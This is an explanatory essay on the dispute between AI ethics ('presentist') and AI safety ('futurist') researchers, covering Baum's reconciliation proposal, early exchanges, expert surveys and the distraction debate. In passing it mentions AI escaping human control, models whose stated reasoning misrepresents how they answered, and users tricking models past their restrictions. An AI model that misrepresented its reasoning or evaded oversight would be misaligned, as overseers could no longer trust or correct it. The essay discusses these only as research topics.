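# Strategies for reconciling presentist and futurist factions in AI

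## The two factions and what it would mean to reconcile them

Researchers who study how artificial intelligence (AI) affects society disagree about whether to focus on present or future systems. Some examine systems already in use, such as software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, and document whom they harm. Others fear that future systems, more capable than people in almost every field, might escape human control and in the worst case kill everyone. Since the mid-2010s the two groups have argued, sometimes bitterly, over where researchers' time, public attention and money should go.

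The names "futurist" and "presentist" come from *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute. Baum gives the futurists' core claim as "Attention should go to the potential for radically transformative long-term AI" and the presentists' as "Attention should go to existing and near-term AI."

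Taken literally, the two factions' claims are compatible, and Baum noted that some experts accept both. The claims conflict only if attention is so scarce that more for one kind of AI means less for the other. Most of the hostility in the dispute comes from that added assumption.

### Where the two claims come from

Baum traced the futurists to the first decades of AI research, when pioneers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think like people before long. In 1965, Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine improves itself until it far surpasses human intellect. The early predictions failed, the field went through a lean period known as the AI winter, and most researchers turned to narrow systems built for one job. These systems became mainstream AI, and researchers grew somewhat embarrassed about the old predictions. Two developments then revived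 the debate. Deep learning, which trains large networks on data, began to produce useful products and made the grander forecasts seem less absurd. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, followed by warnings from celebrities such as Elon Musk, won the futurists a serious hearing and provoked a backlash.

Baum found two largely unrelated motives behind the futurist claim. Some futurists want to build a machine with general intelligence, able to think across many domains. They think this is different in kind from narrow AI and needs its own line of research, and they accept that their work may have no practical use for a long time.

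Other futurists start from ethics. If all lives count equally, future lives count too, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now. These futurists therefore focus on whatever could alter the whole course of civilisation, as an AI that took over the world would. Their argument holds even if such an AI is unlikely and centuries away. On this view, transformative AI competes for attention with nuclear war and climate change, and hardly at all with biased software. Baum admitted that this can seem harsh. Racial bias in criminal sentencing becomes a lower priority unless its effects last, even though the principle behind that ranking, equal concern for every person, also condemns racial bias.

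Presentists also differ among themselves. When Baum wrote, most AI researchers were presentists, largely for professional reasons. They liked working on real systems and regarded talk of distant AI as untestable. They also worried about their reputations. Baum quotes a history of the field that describes researchers avoiding the subject because they might "risk losing our respectability". Some had seen hype end in disillusionment before and resented any mention of long-term AI. Other presentists care about the people whom AI harms now, through discrimination, lost jobs, unsafe medical devices or military robots. Officials, who also tend to focus on the near term, are receptive to their concerns.

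Baum based these descriptions on reading, observation and conversation rather than a survey, so they show that the motives exist but not how common each one is. Still, they make the factions look much less unified. An engineer who thinks ethics is somebody else's job and a scholar of discrimination may both be presentists but agree on very little else, which is why Baum proposed new factions based on concern for society.

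### The exchanges of 2015 and 2016

The best-known presentist remark comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In an interview carried by Robohub (2015) on 27 February 2015 and preserved in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said it might be a pressing problem in some future century, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". Translation programs had by then processed more text than any person could read in a lifetime and still translated far worse than people did, so he thought human-level AI would need very different algorithms, and nobody knew what those were. He worried more about jobs. He repeated the Mars comparison at a conference in March 2016, and Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he had no objection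 to committees that study the risk, though he did not want to sit on one. People who quote the Mars remark usually leave out this concession.

Three years later, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution will take as well as when the problem will arrive. If astronomers found an asteroid due to strike in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. Russell also thought the Mars comparison was false, because companies and governments were already spending heavily on more capable AI. He suggested that a closer parallel would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. His reply is strong on timing but weaker on Ng's actual doubt, which was whether anyone can do useful work on a machine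 whose design is unknown. The asteroid example doesn't address that doubt, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path.

Ng had called work on future AI unproductive. Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, charged that it did damage by drawing attention and millions of dollars away from people whom AI was already hurting. Her article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which The New York Times (2016) published on 25 June, described warnings about superintelligent machines as "hand-wringing" and "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Her examples of those problems were sexism, racism and other discrimination built into the algorithms that sort people. The distraction claim has been at the centre of the quarrel ever since.

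That October, Crawford developed the point in *Nature* with the law professor Ryan Calo (Crawford and Calo, 2016). They observed that hospitals and courts already relied on AI, although there were no agreed methods for assessing its lasting effects on people. They cited an investigation which found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be mistakenly flagged by software that helped judges estimate the risk of reoffending. They wanted researchers from law, sociology, philosophy and other disciplines to study AI systems in their social setting, and funders to pay for the work.

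A third dispute, in the autumn of 2016, was about what experts believed. Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, had asked 193 fellows of the field's main American society when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies. Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never. Etzioni treated anything past 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw a threat to humanity.

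In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe objected that Etzioni had never asked about a threat. In Bostrom's survey of the 100 most cited AI researchers, which did ask, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or catastrophic on balance. Bostrom's case also did not depend on superintelligence coming soon, as he said in his book. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey and was still worried. Dafoe and Russell added that Etzioni's headline could just as fairly have been that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

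Dafoe and Russell were right that a survey question about dates cannot show what people think about danger. Still, the two sides were closer than either article suggested. Etzioni disagreed about the urgency, but Inverse reported that he considered malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about on a scale of 50 or 100 years.

### How the labels changed

Few people now call themselves presentists or futurists. The usual names are AI ethics, for the research community centred on fairness, accountability and present social harms, and AI safety, for the community centred on loss of control and catastrophic risk. These meanings are fairly recent. According to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*, "AI safety" once referred to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, and as late as 2020 some scholars used "AI ethics and society" for the whole field, including superintelligence.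 Outsiders could easily miss the change. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) recounts that Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing expert who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on safety, had thought the two phrases were near synonyms until he learned that the two communities "despise each other".

The communities also developed separately. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) traces AI safety to writing by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, and AI ethics to older research on the social effects of algorithms, which grew as deployed systems began to do visible harm. AI ethics has two leading conferences, both dating from 2018. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) reports that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that much of its work appears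 as preprints and blog posts. Because the two communities did not begin as one, the linguist Emily Bender rejected talk of a "schism" as ahistorical in a 2023 post that OODA Loop excerpted.

The newer names correspond only roughly to Baum's. AI ethics covers the presentists who care about society, and AI safety covers the futurists who do. Neither name covers an engineer who improves search engines and ignores social questions, or an enthusiast who wants general intelligence for its own sake.

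These labels also mislead in ways that give offence. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) objects to each of them. "Near-term" suggests short-sightedness, although bias and inequality will be around for the foreseeable future. "Long-term" makes its users sound far-sighted, although a failure to control AI could do serious harm within a decade. Reserving "ethics" for one side ignores that concern for distant generations is itself a position in moral philosophy, and using "safety" only for the other implies that a biased policing tool isn't a safety issue for the people it singles out. The paper also denies that there are only two camps, since people who agree about extinction may disagree about open-source models, corporate power or whether anyone can quantify intelligence. Writers keep using the labels because they need some shorthand, and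 *Measuring the Machine* (2026) adopts them openly "for the sake of convenience".

### What the disagreement is about

If the labels are poor, it helps to ask what they stand for. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate choices about what to study:

- **Capabilities:** current AI systems, or much more advanced ones.
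- **Impacts:** immediate effects on society, or effects much further into the future.
- **Certainty:** issues that researchers understand fairly well, or more speculative ones.
- **Extremity:** impacts at every scale, or chiefly those that may be very large.

Each of these dimensions is a spectrum, and a researcher's position on one can differ from their position on another. Someone who asks whether today's algorithms could make inequality permanent is studying the distant impacts of present capabilities. That question fits neither camp, and Prunkl and Whittlestone thought researchers had neglected it for that reason. They placed most of their own work between the two camps as well.

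Capabilities and impacts describe what people study, but on Prunkl and Whittlestone's account, certainty and extremity come closer to explaining why they study it. The problems with the highest stakes tend to be speculative, so researchers often have to accept less certainty to work on them, or choose smaller problems they can be more confident about. Ng prioritized certainty, while Bostrom prioritized scale. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggested that this tension perhaps drives the division more than anything else, and they used it to reinterpret the dispute over Etzioni's survey. In their view, Etzioni and Bostrom seemed to disagree about dates but actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

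The years since have supported them, because much of the separation between the four has come simply with the passage of time. When Etzioni spoke to Inverse, AI systems routinely failed an eighth-grade science test. In 2026 Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a commercial language model to classify how more than 3,500 research papers treated the opposing field, then checked a portion of the results by hand. The topics they list under AI safety include language models whose written reasoning does not reflect how they reached an answer, and users who trick models into ignoring their restrictions. Both are problems with systems that people use today. Even the survey's range of 10 to 25 years, which so few respondents picked, began in 2026. Much of what Baum could call long-term has arrived or is expected soon, so a presentist who attends to "existing and near-term AI" must now attend to a good part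 of what futurists worried about.

The factions still disagree even though they no longer differ on timing, which suggests that timing was never the only cause. Bristow and colleagues identify two deeper differences. AI safety researchers generally think that continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control, while AI ethics researchers consider the probability of this negligible for the foreseeable future. Safety researchers also tend to prioritize the interests of the greatest number, including future people, while ethics researchers prioritize those who already bear the heaviest burdens. Evidence might in principle settle the disagreement about uncontrollable agents, but not how to weigh a small risk to everyone against a certain injury to a few. A side's worldview consists of such beliefs about what AI will become, which harms matter most and what counts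 as evidence.

### What reconciliation means

Baum wanted the factions to spend less energy debating each other and more on activities that both consider worthwhile. Reconciliation in this sense ends or reduces the quarrel without requiring either side to give up its view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly distinguishes reconciling theories, which means making them consistent, from reconciling people or groups, which means improving relations between parties formerly at odds. Groups can reconcile in this second sense even if they were never united, so Bender's point about history does not rule it out.

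Reconciliation differs from persuasion, merger and truce. Dafoe and Russell wanted to persuade readers that the risk was real, and had they convinced every presentist, the quarrel would have ended because there were no presentists left. A merger goes further than reconciliation, towards a single field with common venues and a common agenda. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) leans towards a merger in calling for shared research programmes. A truce requires less than reconciliation, because the parties only have to stop attacking each other and can go on working separately.

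Accounts differ on how much more than a truce reconciliation requires. A passage in IARS's *Reconciliation Library* explains that, on some accounts, two parties are reconciled only if their relations improved because they dealt with past injuries and suspicions. Baum's version does not require this. He looked for joint activities and did not address old grievances, which makes his proposal easier to carry out but also easier for an aggrieved party to refuse. Reconciliation can also be partial. *Reconciliation Aspects, Growth and Sequences* (2007), a study of conflicts in general, treats who reconciles as a separate question from how far, how symmetrically and in what respects they do so.

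The argument over Etzioni's survey ended in a small personal reconciliation. His article had quoted an anonymous colleague who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. In his response to Dafoe and Russell, Etzioni apologised for using the quotation, said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology, and listed three things on which he and his critics agreed, but he did not change his mind about superintelligence.

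Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways that whole communities deal with the divide, according to how directly each side engages with the other and how far it brings the two sets of concerns together.

| Mode | What people do | What it can achieve | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | Actively try to discredit or delegitimise the other side | Brings out rival ideas of evidence and authority | Personal attacks and caricature |
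| Disengagement | Refuse to engage with the substance of the dispute | Keeps technical work clear of divisive arguments | Leaves stereotypes in place |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Pursue separate agendas, share venues and acknowledge the other side only in words | Lets a broad coalition face regulators together | Neglects problems that fall between the fields |
| Critical bridging | Map their differences openly and look in good faith for joint work | Produces shared definitions, tests and standards | Costs effort, and may not always be feasible or desirable |

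The early exchanges fit the scheme quite well. The Trump comparison was radical confrontation. Ng was happy for others to form a committee but refused to sit on it, which was closer to disengagement, by far the most common mode in the research papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified. A truce would look like compartmentalized coexistence. Baum was already attempting critical bridging in October 2016, arguing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (Baum 2016) that the same technical research could help to stop a military drone from killing civilians and a future superintelligence from harming people as a side effect of its task.

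Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish three kinds of bridging. Bridging communities means building social and institutional links between researchers, bridging worldviews means addressing the moral and political values behind each side's priorities, and bridging problems means finding questions that both fields need to answer. One such question is how AI models work internally. AI ethics researchers want explanations that people can act on when an automated decision goes against them, and AI safety researchers want to see what a model is doing so that they can monitor and control it.

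Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh defend only bridging problems. They argue that communities with different priorities and funders may be unable to come together, and perhaps should not, since a forced synthesis could dilute independent lines of inquiry that are worth keeping apart. This is more a caution than a finding, because they studied papers and left the question of whether the people or their values could be brought closer to sociologists and anthropologists.

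Baum and later writers have proposed four strategies, which differ in how much reconciliation they attempt. The factions could emphasize the goals they share. They could unite against a third party that both have reason to resist. They could treat each other with respect while they continue to disagree. Or they could agree on particular measures, each faction for its own reasons, without trying to change their worldviews.

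## Shared goals and Baum's proposal to redraw the factions

Baum thought the most important difference among AI researchers was whether they care how AI affects society, not whether they are presentists or futurists. Both factions include people who care about this.

Baum starts by observing that both factions find AI interesting and important, unlike the many people who pay it little attention. He admits this may seem banal. His next premise is more substantial: a significant part of each faction cares about AI's effects on society. Futurists come to AI through their interest in a type of effect, while presentists start with a type of AI and ask what it does to people. They end up studying different machines and harms, but they can agree that AI's effects are worth studying and improving.

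Each faction also includes people who care mainly about the AI itself. Baum attributes this to the incentives in science. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on "intellectual merit" and "broader impacts", meaning their significance for society, but intellectual merit wins grants and places in top journals. Baum's 2016 column gives an example from each faction. Much work on image and speech recognition aims at better recognition and little else, and some people who hope to build superintelligence give little thought to controlling it.

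Baum concludes that the crucial distinction is between two attitudes, which define his new factions. Societalists hold that "AI should be developed for its impacts for society", while intellectualists hold that it "should be developed for its own sake, i.e. for its intellectual merit."

The conclusion also requires that this division matter more than the one over time horizons. Baum's practical reason for thinking so is that anyone who worries about AI's harms, present or future, will struggle in a field that builds AI for its own sake. His moral reason is that everyone, including AI researchers, has a responsibility to help society. Baum concedes in a footnote that not everyone accepts this, and he does not defend it further. But it is much easier to defend than either faction's ranking of harms, because an engineer can accept it without believing any forecast about superintelligence or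 any theory of what we owe to future people.

The practical reason for redrawing the factions depends on how many researchers are indifferent to society. If few are, the new division puts almost everyone on the same side, where presentists and futurists will still disagree.

### Crawford's paragraph, rewritten

Baum rewrote a passage from Crawford's *New York Times* article to show how the realignment would change the debate. In the original, Crawford argues that prominent people's warnings about superintelligence attract money and prompt conferences, and that they distract from present harms.

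Baum kept the structure but blamed a different distraction. In his version, prominent people celebrate AI as a triumph of science, which attracts the money and the conferences. He writes that this "intellectual triumphalism" distracts people from the problems that AI creates for society. He lists inequality at work, at home and in the courts, the safety of medical products and self-driving cars, and the ethics of military AI. At the end he adds "some chance" of an existential threat.

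Both sides lose something in Baum's version. He puts the futurists' great danger last and hedges it. He also replaces Crawford's sentence about sexism, racism and other discrimination built into algorithms with the word "inequality". Baum may only have wanted to make room for other harms. But the title of Crawford's article refers to a "white guy problem", and Baum's complaint about excessive enthusiasm for science is different and milder. He also keeps the claim about distraction and directs it at a different group.

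### Making concern for society normal

Besides technical research and policy that would help with both present and future AI, Baum wanted societalists to change the norms of the field. He took the idea partly from Stuart Russell, who in 2015 had urged AI researchers to stop "building pure intelligence for its own sake" and to make concern for the consequences part of "how practitioners define what they do". Baum thought persuading many researchers together would often work better than persuading them one at a time. Once aiming to benefit society is normal, more people are available to work on beneficial designs and policies, and fewer object. He assumed that researchers who try to help mostly succeed.

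Baum advised starting with near-term issues such as discrimination, military robots and medical safety. Most AI researchers work on near-term AI, and these problems already exist or soon will, so it is easier to persuade people to address them. He also described two ways that norms formed around these issues could help with long-term AI.

What is now long-term AI may one day be near-term AI. If norms of caring about AI's effects on society last until then, people who care about the effects of current systems will turn to the new ones. Baum compared this to norms against slavery, racism and sexism, and to the slow advance of interdisciplinary research in universities. People who care about society are also likely to think about ethics, and some of them will think about future generations, which is how many futurists became futurists.

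The comparison with racism is weaker than it looks, because a norm can last for decades without anyone noticing that a new technology violates it. The norm against racism has lasted, yet courts still adopted software that wrongly flagged black defendants more often than white ones.

A presentist might also notice that both mechanisms end with more people working on the futurists' problem. Some get there by waiting and others by thinking about ethics. Baum calls this a win for both sides because the near-term societalists grow in number first. That is true, but he describes no corresponding process by which futurists come to care about biased software, so a presentist could see the plan as a way to recruit people to the futurists' side.

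### What researchers have said since

If Baum's durability argument is right, AI researchers should have kept their concern for society and extended it to more powerful systems as those came closer. AI has advanced enough since 2018 to test this prediction.

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report the longest series of figures, from surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Each survey asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research compared with how much it did at the time. The share who wanted more priority was 49 per cent in 2016, 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. Much of the rise may have come by 2019, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 68 per cent of respondents to a survey that year wanted AI safety, broadly defined, to have more priority.

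Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at minimizing AI's risks rather than improving its capabilities, a definition broad enough for both factions. In a small experiment in 2023, they showed all respondents four examples of such research and showed half of them a fifth, about bias in AI. The extra example made no difference to the answers. If presentists and futurists had been fighting over the word "safety" throughout the field, the bias example would probably have attracted some respondents or put others off.

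The same researchers worried about both kinds of harm. When asked about the next thirty years, 86 per cent thought that AI-generated falsehoods such as deepfakes deserved substantial or extreme concern. 73 per cent thought the same about dangerous groups using AI to make things like engineered viruses, and 71 per cent about worsening economic inequality. When Grace and colleagues ranked eleven scenarios by how many people chose "extreme concern", biased systems that deepen injustice came just above a powerful AI that causes a catastrophe because its goals are wrong.

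The shared concern therefore exists, but it is less clear whether it grows as powerful AI approaches. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' forecasts for general human-level performance moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on the question, but the share who wanted more safety research rose by only two points. Most respondents in 2023 also thought that Russell's central worry, that an advanced AI will give you exactly what you ask for and not what you want, was a very important problem or one of the field's most important. However, they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. It is easy to say that society should do more, and these answers don't show whether anyone changed their own research.

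O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, came closer to measuring the norm that Baum wanted. They surveyed 4,260 researchers in the summer of 2024, and two thirds agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for those systems' effects. But when they asked each researcher for their biggest worry, only 3.4 per cent of answers concerned existential risk, the futurists' signature concern, and 4.5 per cent concerned bias, the presentists' signature concern. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6 per cent.

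These results seem to conflict with the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier survey's framing, because it asked for probabilities of catastrophe. Their own question can understate concern about extinction, since someone who puts lost jobs first may also fear extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that, in the 2024 survey, more researchers worried about controlling advanced AI than the figure for existential risk suggests. Only about 5 per cent of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey completed it, so its percentages are rough.

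There is less evidence on whether ethical reflection turns presentists into futurists, and what there is doesn't support the idea. In the 2024 survey, 5 per cent of researchers who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not. These groups differ in what they expect AI to become, but not necessarily in what they think we owe to future generations. The correlation also can't show which belief came first.

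In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is the best sign of a norm that reaches beyond AI safety. Safety researchers agreed most strongly, averaging 4.71 on a five-point scale, but academics and engineers also averaged well above the midpoint. Only 17 per cent of the experts thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

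Experts have since come to see some long-term risks as near-term ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths or financial losses above 100 billion dollars, a threshold far below extinction. The five harms they expected to be most severe included dangerous capabilities and weapons, but also false information and the centralization of power, which are the kinds of harm that concern presentists.

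People inside the companies had also begun to describe loss of control as a present problem. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing such development. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 35 per cent of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. Because the two surveys are separate, the difference is only weak evidence of a change in opinion.

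All this roughly matches Baum's prediction, but it could also have happened if his norms had no effect and researchers were simply reacting to more powerful machines, or if the employees who signed had always been futurists. Durability in his sense requires that people who learned to care about discrimination or medical safety extended that concern to superhuman AI. None of these surveys followed the same people over time, so they cannot show that anyone did.

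### Who the intellectualists are

Baum's realignment needs intellectualists as opponents, but they are hard to find. O'Donovan and colleagues summarize the nearest thing to a count, a survey of 475 members of the field's main American society. When asked to choose, 77 per cent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of directly pursuing AGI, and 23 per cent chose AGI. Intellectualists probably make up less than 23 per cent, since a person may pursue AGI in the hope that it will cure diseases. In the 2024 survey, only 1.4 per cent said nothing about AI worried them.

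In Baum's defence, people tend to give respectable answers in surveys, and he was complaining about what the field rewards. A researcher who sincerely wants to help society may still spend every working day on a benchmark because that work gets published.

O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of another attitude, a "division of moral labour" in which scientists answer for the research and society answers for how people use it. Nearly a quarter of the worries they collected were about use, such as misuse or overreliance. Somebody with this attitude cares about society but considers looking after it someone else's job, and so belongs partly to each of Baum's new factions. The new factions' core claims are also compatible, just as the old ones were. A researcher can love a problem for its own sake and also want the solution to do some good, and Baum says that societalists may do intellectually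 ambitious work.

Read literally, Baum's definition of a societalist also includes people whom neither old faction would welcome. For example, an accelerationist, who believes that slowing or regulating AI is more dangerous than AI itself, qualifies if they argue entirely from the benefits to society.

A more serious gap is that Baum said little about profit as a reason for building AI. He discussed pay as an obstacle to hiring officials, noting that lucrative private salaries kept AI experts out of government and hoping that strong norms would lead some to take a public post for less. But a company that builds a system to beat its rivals is not doing so for intellectual merit, and benefit to society may be at most a secondary aim. In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, most researchers thought that the technology industry played too big a role in setting research priorities.

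The researcher Jacob Coxon made a sharper version of this complaint when resigning from Anthropic in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of caring more about winning the AI race than about protecting the public. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported that Coxon warned the industry had not absorbed the "civilizational stakes" of the rush towards superintelligence. Yet The Attack Surface, a newsletter, lists Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist among the 1,224 people who had by then signed the July statement.

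Coxon and the signatories may all have been sincere. According to the July statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so even a firm staffed entirely by societalists could race if its leaders believed that a less careful rival would otherwise win. Norms change what individuals want, but researchers at the companies that build the most powerful AI are often not free to act on what they want. Baum's assumption that researchers who try to help mostly succeed works best where they have that freedom.

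### How much a shared goal settles

Even if nearly every AI researcher became a societalist, they might agree only that AI should benefit society. In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls distinguished a concept, which is a general idea that people share, from rival conceptions of what it requires. People can agree that justice matters, for example, and still disagree about what is just.

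Bristow and colleagues use this distinction to suggest that critics of AI safety can reject a particular conception of it, such as one that treats the arrival of AGI as desirable, while keeping the concept. The distinction also counts against Baum's shared goal of "benefiting society", because that goal is a concept and the factions were disagreeing about conceptions of it.

Biased criminal sentencing is the hardest case, because Baum concedes that it may count for little on the futurist view. For example, an official with one grant to award might have to choose between an audit of sentencing software that would spare 1,000 defendants an extra year in prison each and safety research that would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a billion. Among the 8 billion people now alive, the research would save eight lives on average, or perhaps 300 years of life, so even an official who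 wants to maximise total welfare might prefer the audit. But if a trillion people could live in the future and the official counts them equally, the research would save another 1,000 lives on average, which outweighs the benefit of the audit.

An egalitarian official might fund the audit in either case, because the defendants already bear an unjust burden that a tiny improvement in everyone else's odds would not relieve. Both officials are societalists, but their shared goal is not enough to determine which grant to make.

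Concern about path dependence can make the futurist care more about the defendants. Path dependence is the tendency of flaws built into a technology today to become harder to remove later, and Bristow and colleagues observe that both communities seem to worry about it. If biased software shaped the courts for generations, the harm would add up in a futurist's calculation as well. But the defendants' claim would then depend on what happens to other people long after the defendants are released. Many presentists would reply that a person wrongly in prison already has a strong enough claim.

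Baum expected disagreements like this. He wrote that societalists will always dispute which effects matter most, and called this "normal ethical and political debate". He thought they could handle it as people in politics do, by looking for aligned interests, trading favours and compromising. He never promised that a shared goal would end the argument, but the goal does set a minimum standard, since it rules out researchers who think the consequences are no one's concern.

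The comparison with politics is only partly reassuring, though. When political bargaining fails, elections, courts and budget votes still produce a decision, and the losers can try again at the next election. AI researchers have no such procedures. Funders and companies decide what gets done, and presentists who believe these decision-makers already favour the futurists have little to bargain with and no scheduled chance to change the outcome.

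## Whether attention to one kind of harm takes it from the other

Presentists who believe that funders and officials favour the futurists often repeat Crawford's distraction claim, that attention to future catastrophe takes attention away from present harms. If they are right, every strategy for reconciliation becomes harder, because any success for one side is a loss for the other. Häggström recounts a surge of such complaints after two open letters in spring 2023, one calling for a pause in AI development and the other warning of extinction.

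### What attention to extinction might use up

Some critics worry about how talk of existential risk affects public debate. Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, argued that such talk helps technology companies and lets a uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities go unheard. In an interview quoted in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that concentrating on existential threats "only takes the focus away" from what matters now.

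Others worry about policymakers' time. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that AI companies publish research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argued more mildly that policymakers should understand the existential threat but, because resources are scarce, spend most of their time on more urgent risks.

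Another complaint is about money and talent. Bristow and colleagues report that AI ethics researchers see AI safety as better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential jobs. Some AI safety researchers deny any such imbalance.

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues defended the distraction claim most carefully, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*. They rejected the reply that society can make every AI risk a priority, arguing that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics cannot study everything, and funders have to choose. They added that public attention is also limited and tends to converge because people take cues from each other about what matters. They concluded that making extinction a global priority would divert effort from privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. They compared extinction by AI to an asteroid strike,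 which could also be catastrophic but receives relatively little spending because it is so improbable.

They also argued that a rule written for superintelligence may work badly against present harms. Limiting the release of open-source models makes sense if the aim is to stop an AI from escaping human control, but it could hinder efforts to make AI more transparent and prevent monopolies. More attention to AI would not resolve a conflict like this, because the two sides would still want opposite rules.

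Richards and colleagues objected only to ranking extinction by AI alongside nuclear war and pandemics, and did not want research on extinction to stop. They expected some of that research, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour in AI systems, to be useful soon.

### How both fields could gain

Häggström offers a simple model of the dispute, in which AI safety and AI ethics are neighbouring fields that together make up a larger one, all systematic thinking about what AI does to society. If the attention available to the larger field is fixed, any attention AI safety gains comes from AI ethics. But attention to AI safety may also persuade people that the larger field as a whole matters. The larger field then gets more attention, some of which goes to AI ethics, and AI ethics may end up with more than it had before.

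AI ethics can gain attention even if its share falls, provided total attention grows enough. Suppose total attention changes from T to T′ and the share going to AI ethics falls from s to s′. AI ethics gains if s′T′ is greater than sT, or equivalently if T′/T is greater than s/s′. If its share falls from 70 to 50 per cent, s/s′ is 1.4, so total attention must grow by more than 40 per cent for AI ethics to gain.

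| | Before | Total grows 20% | Total grows 40% | Total grows 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total attention | 100 | 120 | 140 | 160 |
| AI ethics' share | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Attention to AI ethics | 70 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Attention to AI safety | 30 | 60 | 70 | 80 |

At the break-even point, attention to AI safety has more than doubled, while attention to AI ethics is unchanged. People in AI ethics might understandably feel crowded out even though their field has lost nothing.

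They might also be right, because the effect of warnings about extinction has to be measured against what would have happened without them. Suppose that AI ethics had 70 of 100 units of attention before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and that the release alone would have raised the total to 160 and kept the AI ethics share at 70 per cent, or 112 units. If the warnings then cut that share to 50 per cent without raising the total further, AI ethics would get 80 units. That is 10 more than before ChatGPT, but 32 fewer than it would have had without the warnings.

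### What happened to AI ethics in 2023

Häggström treats the direction of the effect as an empirical question and cites two early attempts to answer it. Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and places himself closer to AI safety, compared measures of interest in AI ethics before and after attention to extinction risk surged in spring 2023. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose by half a standard deviation and searches for "AI ethics" by one. Several prominent critics of AI, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before. In August the Ford Foundation gave new grants of more than $1 million each to two leading AI ethics organisations, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Häggström concluded that AI ethics had gained substantially over the year, but warned that the gain could have other causes.

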